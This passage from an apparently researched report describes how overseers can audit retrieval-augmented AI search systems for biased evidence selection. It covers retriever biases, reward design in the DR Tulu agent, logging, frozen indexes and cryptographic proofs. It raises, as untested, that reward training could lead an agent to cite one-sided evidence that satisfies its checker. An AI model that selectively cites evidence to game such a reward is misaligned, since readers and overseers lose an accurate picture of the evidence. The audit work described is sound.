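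Xion and Nejdl conclude that training induces the preference for machine text, and Contriever is good evidence for this. Some of their other evidence is weaker. After they trained E5 on MS MARCO themselves, it ranked either version of the right document first for only 25% of questions, down from 53%, so its change in preference could be a side effect of that decline. However, the E5 that its developers released does favor machine text on these questions, and it performs much better. In their test, the popular explanation that retrievers favor text a language model can easily predict did about as well as chance. Llama 2 is an old model, and retrievers may treat the prose of newer ones differently.

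### Documents that look relevant whatever the question

People can label only a few documents as relevant in a retriever's training data, and training uses many of the rest as wrong answers. If the labeled documents happen to share a style, the retriever may learn to reward that style. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call the result a relevance prior, meaning how likely a document is to count as relevant before anyone asks a question.

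They first planted a cue to show that this can happen. In one version of the experiment, they put a meaningless tag at the start of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. Two small retrievers trained on this set had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. The effect disappeared when the tag was equally common in both groups, and BM25 never showed it.

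To study a retriever that people actually use, the researchers took the embeddings that BGE had produced for its own training documents. They trained a simple classifier on these embeddings to tell relevant documents from the others without seeing any query. They then tested it on pairs of new documents, one that people had labeled relevant and one that nobody had judged. The classifier scored the relevant document higher about 93% of the time on FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, 76% on real Google searches and 55% on forum answers. It did no better than guessing on SciFact and NFCorpus, which cover scientific claims and medical information.

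Some of the classifier's high accuracy figures come from easy tests. It was right about 90% of the time on a set of climate claims, for example, but the relevant documents in that set are about climate, while the others can be about any topic in Wikipedia.

A preference matters to an overseer if it makes good documents harder to find. Valentini and colleagues measured this with a score they call findability, the average of 1/rank over the queries a document is relevant to. A document that ranks first for one query and fourth for another gets (1 + 1/4)/2, or 0.625. In all three dense retrievers they tested, findability rose with the relevance prior on most datasets. With BM25, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

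They also matched 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with a high prior to similar ones with a low prior, using ten features such as length, vocabulary and the number of names. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily, and the gap was much smaller for BM25. Differences between the queries may explain part of the gap. In one pair, a paragraph about Britain's National Railway Museum got a question about why museums preserve historical vehicles, while a paragraph about a commercial building in Iowa got one about how communities rebuild after disasters, which many other documents would answer better. Valentini and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect outside the experiment with the tag.

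Documents with a high prior tended to be broad, self-contained explanations. Those with a low prior tended to be fragments, niche topics and, among forum answers, step-by-step instructions for a specific task. Among scientific abstracts, the favored ones more often reported clinical findings under capitalized headings. However, a language model given this description sorted new abstracts correctly only 59% of the time, so the 30 cold studies would probably differ little in this respect. The preference is more worrying when the best evidence is a repair log or an obscure technical note.

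### Passages that contain the expected answer

A retriever built from a language model also inherits what that model knows. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects what it finds. One of their queries asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, and two of the candidate passages are:

- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India."
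- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria."

Both passages address the question equally well, so a retriever that only matched passages to queries would score them about equally. The researchers measured how much more probable "India" was than "Bulgaria" according to the underlying model, and how much higher the retriever scored the first passage. They did this for 1,000 facts with each of eight retrievers. The two measures correlated for every retriever, from 0.21 for DPR, an older one, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B.

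In a harder test, the expected answer appeared in a passage about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", and competed with the passage about Bulgarian citizenship. The correlations were lower, at 0.13–0.30, but still positive for all eight. The table shows how often five of the retrievers preferred the passage with the expected answer:

| Retriever | Both passages state the right relation | The expected answer is in a passage about something else |
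|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

Without the bias, the figures would be 50% in the first column of results and 0% in the second. The second column probably overstates the problem, because some of the "wrong" passages are decent evidence. For questions about which country something is in, where the wrong passage might give the location of an organization's headquarters, Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong passage 98% of the time. For places of birth, where the wrong passage might say where the person died, the rate was 41%. The researchers used only facts for which the model already leaned toward the expected answer, so these rates don't apply to questions in general.

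The retrievers' preference for answers the model has already learned is unobjectionable when it ranks a right answer, such as India, above false ones. But search is least useful in those cases, and if the answer has changed since training, the same preference favors outdated pages. Many questions also have several good answers. Avigad and colleagues took such questions from another dataset and compared evidence for an answer the model had learned with evidence for correct answers it hadn't. All the retrievers ranked evidence for the learned answer higher. This may be partly because well-known answers have more and clearer pages written about them.

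The bias seems to come more from the original language model than from its training as a retriever. Each model's beliefs, measured before that training, predicted the finished retriever's preferences about equally well. More knowledgeable models may therefore make this problem worse.

### An echo that starts before the writing

Suppose someone asks which remedies shorten colds, and the retriever's underlying model associates one popular remedy with the question. The retriever then favors passages about that remedy, and the writing model reports them accurately and cites them. Every citation is real, supports its claim and influenced the answer, so it would pass all the tests in the earlier sections. But the evidence agrees with the underlying model's association partly because that association helped to select it.

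The retriever and the writing model probably learned from much the same web pages, in which case both will often have learned the same belief. Readers may then take the citations as independent confirmation of what the model would have written anyway. The effect on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular remedy works, is less clear. Avigad and colleagues varied names and other single words in template sentences, so they didn't test whether a retriever that associates a remedy with benefit ranks favorable trials above unfavorable ones.

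Learned preferences also affect the overseer's own search. Valentini and colleagues built separate classifiers for BGE and two other retrievers, and the classifiers' scores correlated at 0.49–0.69 between retrievers. Some of this agreement is expected because the three classifiers learned from the same labels. But the retrievers had also trained on much of the same data, so they probably share some preferences.

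Suppose, for example, that 15 of the 30 cold studies are written in the style that learned retrievers favor. The system's retriever finds 80% of these and 20% of the rest, or 15 studies in all. If the overseer uses a second retriever with the same preference, the two together will miss about ten studies, nearly all of them in the disfavored style. A capture–recapture estimate based on these two retrievers would put the total at about 22 instead of 30. If the overseer's tool instead finds half of the studies in each style, it also finds 15, but the two together miss only seven or eight.

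### What a search agent earns its reward for

Training can shape which evidence a search agent looks for as well as how the retriever ranks it. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open research agent in enough detail to check what its training rewards. Its developers used reinforcement learning with four rewards, for the answer's content, citations and format, and for the agent's searches.

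To compute the citation reward, a program extracts the claims from an answer, and a language model judges each claim against the snippets it cites:

| Term | How the developers score it |
|---|---|
| Recall (r) | 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if partly, 0 if not. A claim without citations gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does. |
| Precision (p) | 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim, 0 if not. A claim without citations gets 1. |
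| F1 | 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0 |
| Valid citations | The share of cited sources that match a snippet the agent retrieved |

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid citations

In the cold-remedy answer from the section on manual checks, the sources fully support four of the five sentences. The fifth, about severe colds, cites a relevant study that doesn't support it, so r is 0, p is 1 and F1 is 0. Average F1 is 0.8, all six citations are valid, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4, or 0.88. If the model deletes the fifth sentence, the reward rises to 1, as it should.

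But the reward is also 1 if the corpus contains 24 trials that found no benefit. If the model adds a sentence about them and the judge finds it fully supported, the reward stays at 1. If the judge finds it only partly supported, a real risk when a sentence sums up many trials, F1 for that sentence is 0.67 and the reward falls to 0.96. This part of the reward gives the model no credit for mentioning contrary evidence and sometimes penalizes it slightly.

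The search reward doesn't help either, because it is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1. Three searches for favorable trials receive the same reward as three balanced ones. The format reward checks that the response contains a marked answer, at least one citation and at least one query.

The remaining reward, for content, uses a rubric. Before training, another language model reads the results of a search on the question and lists what a good answer should contain. During training, DR Tulu writes eight answers to each question, and the language model compares them, along with their searches, to add new criteria. If the initial search turns up a large trial that found no benefit, or one of the eight answers cites it, mentioning that trial can become a criterion. The rubric writer therefore has some of the information that a reader of a single answer lacks. It works a little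 like the opponent in a debate, but it isn't instructed to look for contrary evidence. When it writes criteria that lower the score, it is instructed to focus on "active mistakes vs missing features".

The rubric also can't correct an omission that all eight answers share. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group, so a criterion that all of them fail has no effect on training, and the developers delete new criteria on which all answers score the same. If each answer had a 10% chance of mentioning the trial, all eight would omit it 43% of the time, and if the chance were 2%, they would omit it 85% of the time. But DR Tulu went through its training questions about 14 times, so even a rare mention would probably earn credit at some point.

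So the reward has no specific penalty for omitting contrary evidence, though the rubric can sometimes penalize it. The teacher model that wrote example answers for an earlier stage of training also had instructions to acknowledge conflicts between sources, and DR Tulu may have learned to do the same from those answers.

Shao and colleagues show that reinforcement learning improved citations by the usual measures. On a benchmark of scientific questions, citation precision rose from 65% to 91% and recall from 52% to 72%. The citation reward may have contributed little to this improvement, since the developers switched it off for most of the training and the agent did about as well without it in a comparison over 650 steps. They didn't measure whether the cited sources represented the evidence fairly, though they list "selective citation" among the harms that such systems could amplify.

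Training might also teach an agent to select evidence that satisfies its checker, though none of the studies above has demonstrated this. The argument is the same one Nakano and colleagues made about WebGPT, with a language model in place of the human judges. Training could favor one-sided searches even if the model never represents a goal of misleading anyone. Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers left citations about as unfaithful as before, but this shows only that training can fail to fix a flaw.

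This can be tested, because the developers have released DR Tulu and its training code. One could give the agent a corpus with six favorable and 24 unfavorable trials, and compare the share of its citations that go to favorable trials before and after reinforcement learning. A rise would support the argument, especially if the rise was smaller when the rubric explicitly required contrary evidence.

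### Testing a retriever from outside

Most of these results come from comparing two documents that differ in only one feature, and an overseer can use the same method. It works best when the overseer can add files to the collection the system searches, such as a hospital's own protocols. On the open web, the overseer would have to publish both documents and wait for the search engine to index them. Documents published this way should be about something harmless and invented, such as the history of a fictional village fair, because a fake clinical trial might end up in the answer to someone's medical question.

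BM25 makes a useful control, because the overseer can choose changes that hardly affect its score or don't affect it at all:

| Difference between the two documents | Effect on the BM25 score | What a consistent preference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The key finding is in the first or the last paragraph | None | Position bias |
| A well-known or an obscure answer, neither of them in the query | None, if the length is the same | Search-by-answer bias |
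| Human text or a language model's rewrite | None, if the length and the query words stay the same | A preference for one kind of author |
| An encyclopedic explanation or step-by-step instructions | Small, if the length and the query words stay the same | A learned relevance preference |

A single pair is very little evidence that a retriever prefers one version. Even with no preference, one version or the other would win at least 15 of 20 comparisons about 4% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold. A test with 20 pairs would almost certainly detect a preference as strong as the 95% that Qwen3-Embedding-8B showed for expected answers. It would detect a preference of 62.5%, like DPR's, less than one time in five, so detecting weaker preferences takes a few hundred pairs.

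The overseer also has to separate the retriever's effect from the writing model's, because a document can be retrieved and still go uncited. This is easier with services that list every page consulted. Otherwise, the overseer can turn search off and put both versions of the document directly into the conversation. If the model cites them equally often that way but strongly favors one when it has to search, the search is the likely cause.

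Comparing the system with a keyword search requires no planted documents. The overseer runs the same question through a keyword tool, adds synonyms such as "nasopharyngitis", and reads the highest-ranking studies that the system never cites. Many will be irrelevant, but if the relevant ones share a feature, such as an unstructured abstract or a finding near the end, the overseer can use matched pairs to test whether that feature makes the system less likely to cite a study.

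To check whether the retriever favors sources that match the model's existing beliefs, the overseer can ask a set of questions with search turned off, record the answers, and ask again with search on. The cited sources will often agree with the first answers because the model was right. There is stronger evidence of favoritism if they agree with those answers noticeably more often than the studies in a good independent review do, especially on questions where the evidence has changed recently.

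Finally, the overseer can keep a fixed set of questions and repeat them whenever the provider announces a new version. Results vary even without an update. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, the two top-ten lists shared 7.7 results on average, and after a week they shared 6.0. The overseer should therefore run the questions several times shortly before and after an update, and compare the change with the ordinary variation. On the web, a larger change could also come from new pages or a new index. In a private collection where no file has changed, it has to come from the system, whether from its retriever, its queries or its writing model.

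## What logs, snapshots and access to the index add

With the operator's records, an overseer could directly answer some questions that outsiders can only test by experiment. Suppose the cold-remedy system searched corpus B, where the six cited studies are favorable and the other 24 found no benefit. How soon an overseer discovers this depends on which records the operator shares.

### Documents retrieved but not cited

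If the list of retrieved documents contains the six cited trials and four others that found no benefit, the writing model had contrary evidence and left it out. If the list contains only the six, the problem is in the queries, the retriever or the corpus.

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited six or seven. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which often searches in several rounds, retrieved about 74 and cited eight.

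However, a list from a single run can be misleading. When the researchers put 80 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant 20 times each, two runs of the same question had on average only 29% of their combined pages in common. Across all 20 runs, the system retrieved 132 different pages per question, and 45% of these appeared just once. An overseer needs lists from many runs to learn what the system can find.

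Lists of the pages a model consulted also have to come from the product that people use. OpenAI gives developers these lists, but its developer service and ChatGPT often find different pages. Jiang and colleagues put the same questions to the developer service and also collected five pages of Google results for each question. Together, the two sets of results included only 26% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited in ChatGPT.

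A list of addresses contains no copyrighted text, and it reveals nothing about users if the overseer asks the questions. The main drawback is probably that it helps people manipulate which pages get cited. Jiang and colleagues wrote partly for companies that want more citations, and they could already use outside signals to predict which pages ChatGPT would cite, among those found by Google or the developer service, with an AUROC of 0.78. The overseer also has to trust that the list is complete, which Strauss and colleagues doubted for OpenAI's logs in 2025.

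### Queries and steps

The queries can show why a search found only one kind of evidence. When asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 70% of runs, so it could easily miss a trial published only in Chinese. GPT-5.4 Thinking ran about 12 queries per answer, and the share that named a particular website to search rose from 25% in the first round to 55% in later rounds. If those websites belonged to companies selling the remedy, that would be a good explanation for the six favorable studies.

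For its reasoning models, the record OpenAI gives developers also distinguishes running a search from opening a page and looking for text within it. An overseer can therefore see whether the model opened a trial's page or relied on the search result. These records are more sensitive than a list of pages because a query often restates the user's question, which in a hospital might include a patient's age and diagnosis. The overseer can avoid most of this problem by auditing with invented patients.

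In a system made of several agents, a log of their messages can show where an error began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced errors this way in three open-source research systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, searcher agents collect passages, researcher agents turn them into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. The method works backward:

1. Find a sentence in the report that its citations don't support.
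2. Compare the sentence with everything its author, the orchestrator, received. If the orchestrator invented the claim, took it from a note without a citation or dropped a necessary citation, the error began there.
3. Otherwise, find the agent that supplied the supporting text and repeat the comparison, until an agent fails it or the trail reaches an original page.

On 20 questions, the method attributed 85% of the errors in the final reports to AI-Q's orchestrator, even though the researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 31%. One reason is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. Another is that the method traces each error back from the report and stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher agent writes an unsupported claim without a citation and the orchestrator repeats it, the method attributes the error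 to the orchestrator for using an uncited note.

The two systems also made different types of error. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic that the source didn't contain. An overseer with only the reports could see that the citations failed but not whether an agent had invented the claim or lost its source.

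AI-Q's orchestrator then received quoted snippets instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 questions, citation precision rose from 88% to 94% and citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors for recall were about 4 points, so the improvement in recall could be due to chance. Tracing finds only errors in what the report contains, so it would find none in a report that accurately cites six favorable trials from corpus B.

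The tracing method uses a language model to reconstruct which evidence led to which claim. Rasheed and colleagues propose that research agents record these links as they work, and that auditors score the result on four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete recorded path back to their sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim.
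- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Contradiction transparency comes closest to detecting cherry-picking, but it covers only the sources the system retrieved. If the system retrieved all 30 studies in corpus B, there would be 6 × 24 = 144 conflicting pairs, and an answer that mentioned none of them would score zero. If it retrieved only the six favorable studies, there would be no conflicts to report and the score would be undefined (0/0). The agent also writes the record itself, so a recorded reasoning step may be a rationalization. The overseer would still need to change the sources and see whether the claim changes.

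### The pages as the model read them

Saved copies let an overseer judge the evidence the model had, even if a page has since changed or moved behind a paywall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* used page text from the systems' logs for this reason. Saved copies also let researchers study the writing separately from the search, as Selvam and Ghosh did when they had a model answer again from the same saved pages.

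They can also show that a system retrieved text contradicting its correct answer. For *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, González and Díaz (2026) built a small collection of five accurate documents and five copies with planted errors. They asked 25 questions, and a language model compared each answer with the text the system had retrieved. They describe four answers that matched the reference even though some of the retrieved text contradicted them. For example, the system correctly dated the execution of Louis XVI to January 21, 1793, but one retrieved passage gave January 28. It also correctly stated that statin treatment usually continues indefinitely, while a retrieved passage said patients could stop after one to three years.

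An overseer who checked only the answer would have found nothing wrong. Most of the four facts are easy to find in reference works, so the model may have picked the right values partly because they were in its training data. If it retrieved two versions of a hospital's own protocol, its training would not help it choose between them, and it might pick the wrong one.

The study is better evidence that such cases exist than that the method finds them reliably. The same model, Mistral Small 4, wrote and judged the answers, and the researchers didn't measure how often it missed conflicts or raised false alarms. They also ran the test on their own company's platform.

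Copyright is the main obstacle to sharing saved pages, since many are paid articles that the operator may have no right to pass on. As a compromise, the operator could save a fingerprint of each page's text, a short code that changes if the text does. An overseer who obtained the article elsewhere could then check whether it was the version the model received.

### Searches on a frozen index

Logs show the results a search returned, but not those ranked just below them. If the operator keeps an unchanging copy of the index and lets the overseer search it, the overseer can repeat the system's query and read the results ranked 6th to 200th. In corpus B, those results might include many of the 24 unfavorable trials. The overseer can also reword the query, knowing that any difference in the results comes from the new wording and not from an update to the index.

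OpenAI's search tool has a mode that uses only cached or indexed results instead of fetching live pages. This removes one source of variation, but the cache isn't a permanent snapshot.

Even with a frozen index, auditors would not see documents that the operator excluded before building it or that no query brings up. The operator has to pay to store old versions, and someone with unlimited searches could gradually copy a valuable collection. A snapshot may also preserve pages that the operator later has to delete, for example because they contain personal data. Limiting the number of searches and how long the operator keeps each snapshot would reduce these problems but also restrict the audit.

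### Random samples and full access

From a random sample of 400 documents, an overseer can estimate what share of the corpus comes from company websites, or is in English, to within about 5 percentage points. But as an earlier section showed, a sample this small would probably contain none of the 24 missing trials if the corpus is large. The overseer has to draw the sample, because an operator could pick documents that make the corpus look better than it is.

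To count the relevant studies, someone has to search the whole collection. A third party that both sides trust could do this under a confidentiality agreement. It could find all the documents that mention the remedy, read them and report that 24 of 30 found no benefit. It could also inspect the operator's rules for excluding documents.

González and Díaz automated part of such a review. A language model extracted facts from each document as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Aconcagua, elevation, 6,961 m", and a program looked for documents that gave different values. In the collection with planted errors, it flagged 58 of 882 facts. But the extraction step missed 6 of 40 facts that the researchers checked in the accurate documents. With scientific evidence, the program would also flag many facts that aren't errors, since two good trials of the same remedy can have different results.

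Full access gives one more organization patient records, licensed articles and trade secrets, which it could leak. Everyone else has to trust its report. Even with full access, the organization can't tell which studies the operator never collected, or which document the model relied on when it wrote a sentence.

### Committing to an index in advance

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how an operator can prove it searched its corpus honestly without publishing the corpus, which may be licensed, private or commercially valuable. The operator might have answered from an old version, cut the search short to save money, or hidden items unfavorable to a sponsor. Qiu, Qu and colleagues propose that the operator publish a fingerprint of the index before answering any questions. If challenged later, the operator can then prove that a result came from that index.

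The fingerprint relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character changes the code, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible. With four documents, the operator builds a hash tree as follows:

1. Hash each document to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Hash these codes in pairs. The hash of h1 and h2 is h12, and the hash of h3 and h4 is h34.
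3. Hash h12 and h34 together to get the root, and publish it.

To prove later that document 3 was in the index, the operator sends the overseer document 3, h4 and h12. The overseer hashes the document to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result matches the published root, the document was in the index in exactly this form. The overseer never sees the other three documents. For an index of a million documents, the operator would send only 20 codes with the document.

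A hash tree also makes random sampling fairer. If the operator numbers the documents before publishing the root, the overseer can pick numbers at random, and the operator can't substitute other documents for the ones picked.

Proving that a document was in the index doesn't prove that it was ranked correctly. To let the overseer check the ranking by repeating the search, the operator could send every embedding that the search examined, with the data needed to authenticate them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, found that this took 77.6 megabytes for one query when each embedding had 3,072 numbers. Their method replaces the embeddings with short codes and cuts data transfer time by up to 99.2%. However, it assumes that whoever built the index is honest and only the company hosting it might cheat. That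 assumption is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server, but not for an AI company that searches its own index.

### What a proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids sending the embeddings at all. It is a short file that shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the private data that went into it. Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, apply this to the kind of search that most large vector databases use. In this search, each embedding has links to others nearby, and the program follows the links toward the query. These are their costs for one query on a 96-core server:

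| Size of the index | Numbers per embedding | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 16.5 kB |
| 100 million | 128 | 2.0 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 16.5 kB |
| 1 million | 960 | 36.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 75.5 kB |

The number of documents hardly affects the time per query, but longer embeddings, which are common for text, increase it. This is partly because the index with longer embeddings also needed a wider search. In a question-answering test, the most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per query. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. In the researchers' comparison, V3DB took 29.2 seconds to reach its best accuracy, finding the nearest item for half of the queries, while Atlas was more accurate in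 0.64 seconds.

At 13.3 seconds per query, an answer that needed 12 searches would take more than two and a half minutes to prove. Operators are unlikely to do this for every user, but they could produce proofs only on demand. If an operator cheated on 1% of queries, a random sample of about 300 past queries would probably expose it, as with checking citations by hand. The operator could refuse to produce a proof, but the overseer would notice the refusal.

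### What a valid proof leaves open

An operator who removed the 24 unfavorable trials from corpus B before publishing the fingerprint could still prove every search correct, because the proof shows only that the results came from the index, not whether the index contains everything it should.

The operator could also keep all 30 trials and make the unfavorable ones hard to find. Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the links in the index connect documents that are close to each other, though they point out that other techniques could. Without such a check, an operator could include a trial but link nothing to it, so no search would reach it. An operator could also train an embedding model that placed unfavorable trials far from the questions people ask. In both cases, the program would follow the agreed rule exactly. Even an index built honestly can miss documents, because the search is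 approximate. With the settings in the table, it finds the nearest item for a little over 90% of queries.

Neither V3DB nor Atlas proves that the query's embedding came from the right model, and neither covers the step after the search, when the writing model selects what to cite. Other researchers are working on proofs for the models.

A proof becomes more useful when a trusted third party has full access to the index. The third party could check the contents and scoring rule of one version and confirm its fingerprint. Anyone could then verify that later results came from that version, without seeing the documents. This seems practical for a hospital's protocols, which change rarely, but less so for a web index, which changes all the time, because every update needs a new fingerprint and, in principle, a new inspection.

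### What outsiders can demand

Most outsiders have no legal right to any of these records. The strongest general rule for access is probably Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, including Google Search and Bing. Designation requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designated services must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and must also give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted.

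Researchers can use this access only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to public health and elections, and what companies do about them. The article doesn't mention retrieval logs, but its wording is broad enough that a researcher could ask which pages Google retrieved for AI Overviews on health questions. Google could object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator would then decide. The article gives an ordinary reader no such right, and it doesn't cover a private system that searches a company's files.

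AI companies also give some outside evaluators access by agreement. These agreements have mostly concerned dangerous capabilities and misaligned behavior, and an evaluator who wanted retrieval logs would have to negotiate for them. Developers receive lists of sources as a product feature, which the provider can change.

Strauss and colleagues want developers, business customers and possibly regulators to insist on a standard record of every search. It would include the query, the documents retrieved, how the system reranked them and which ones it cited, with a permanent identifier for each document. Existing monitoring software can record all this. A hospital choosing between suppliers can make these records and a frozen copy of the index a condition of the contract, without waiting for a law.
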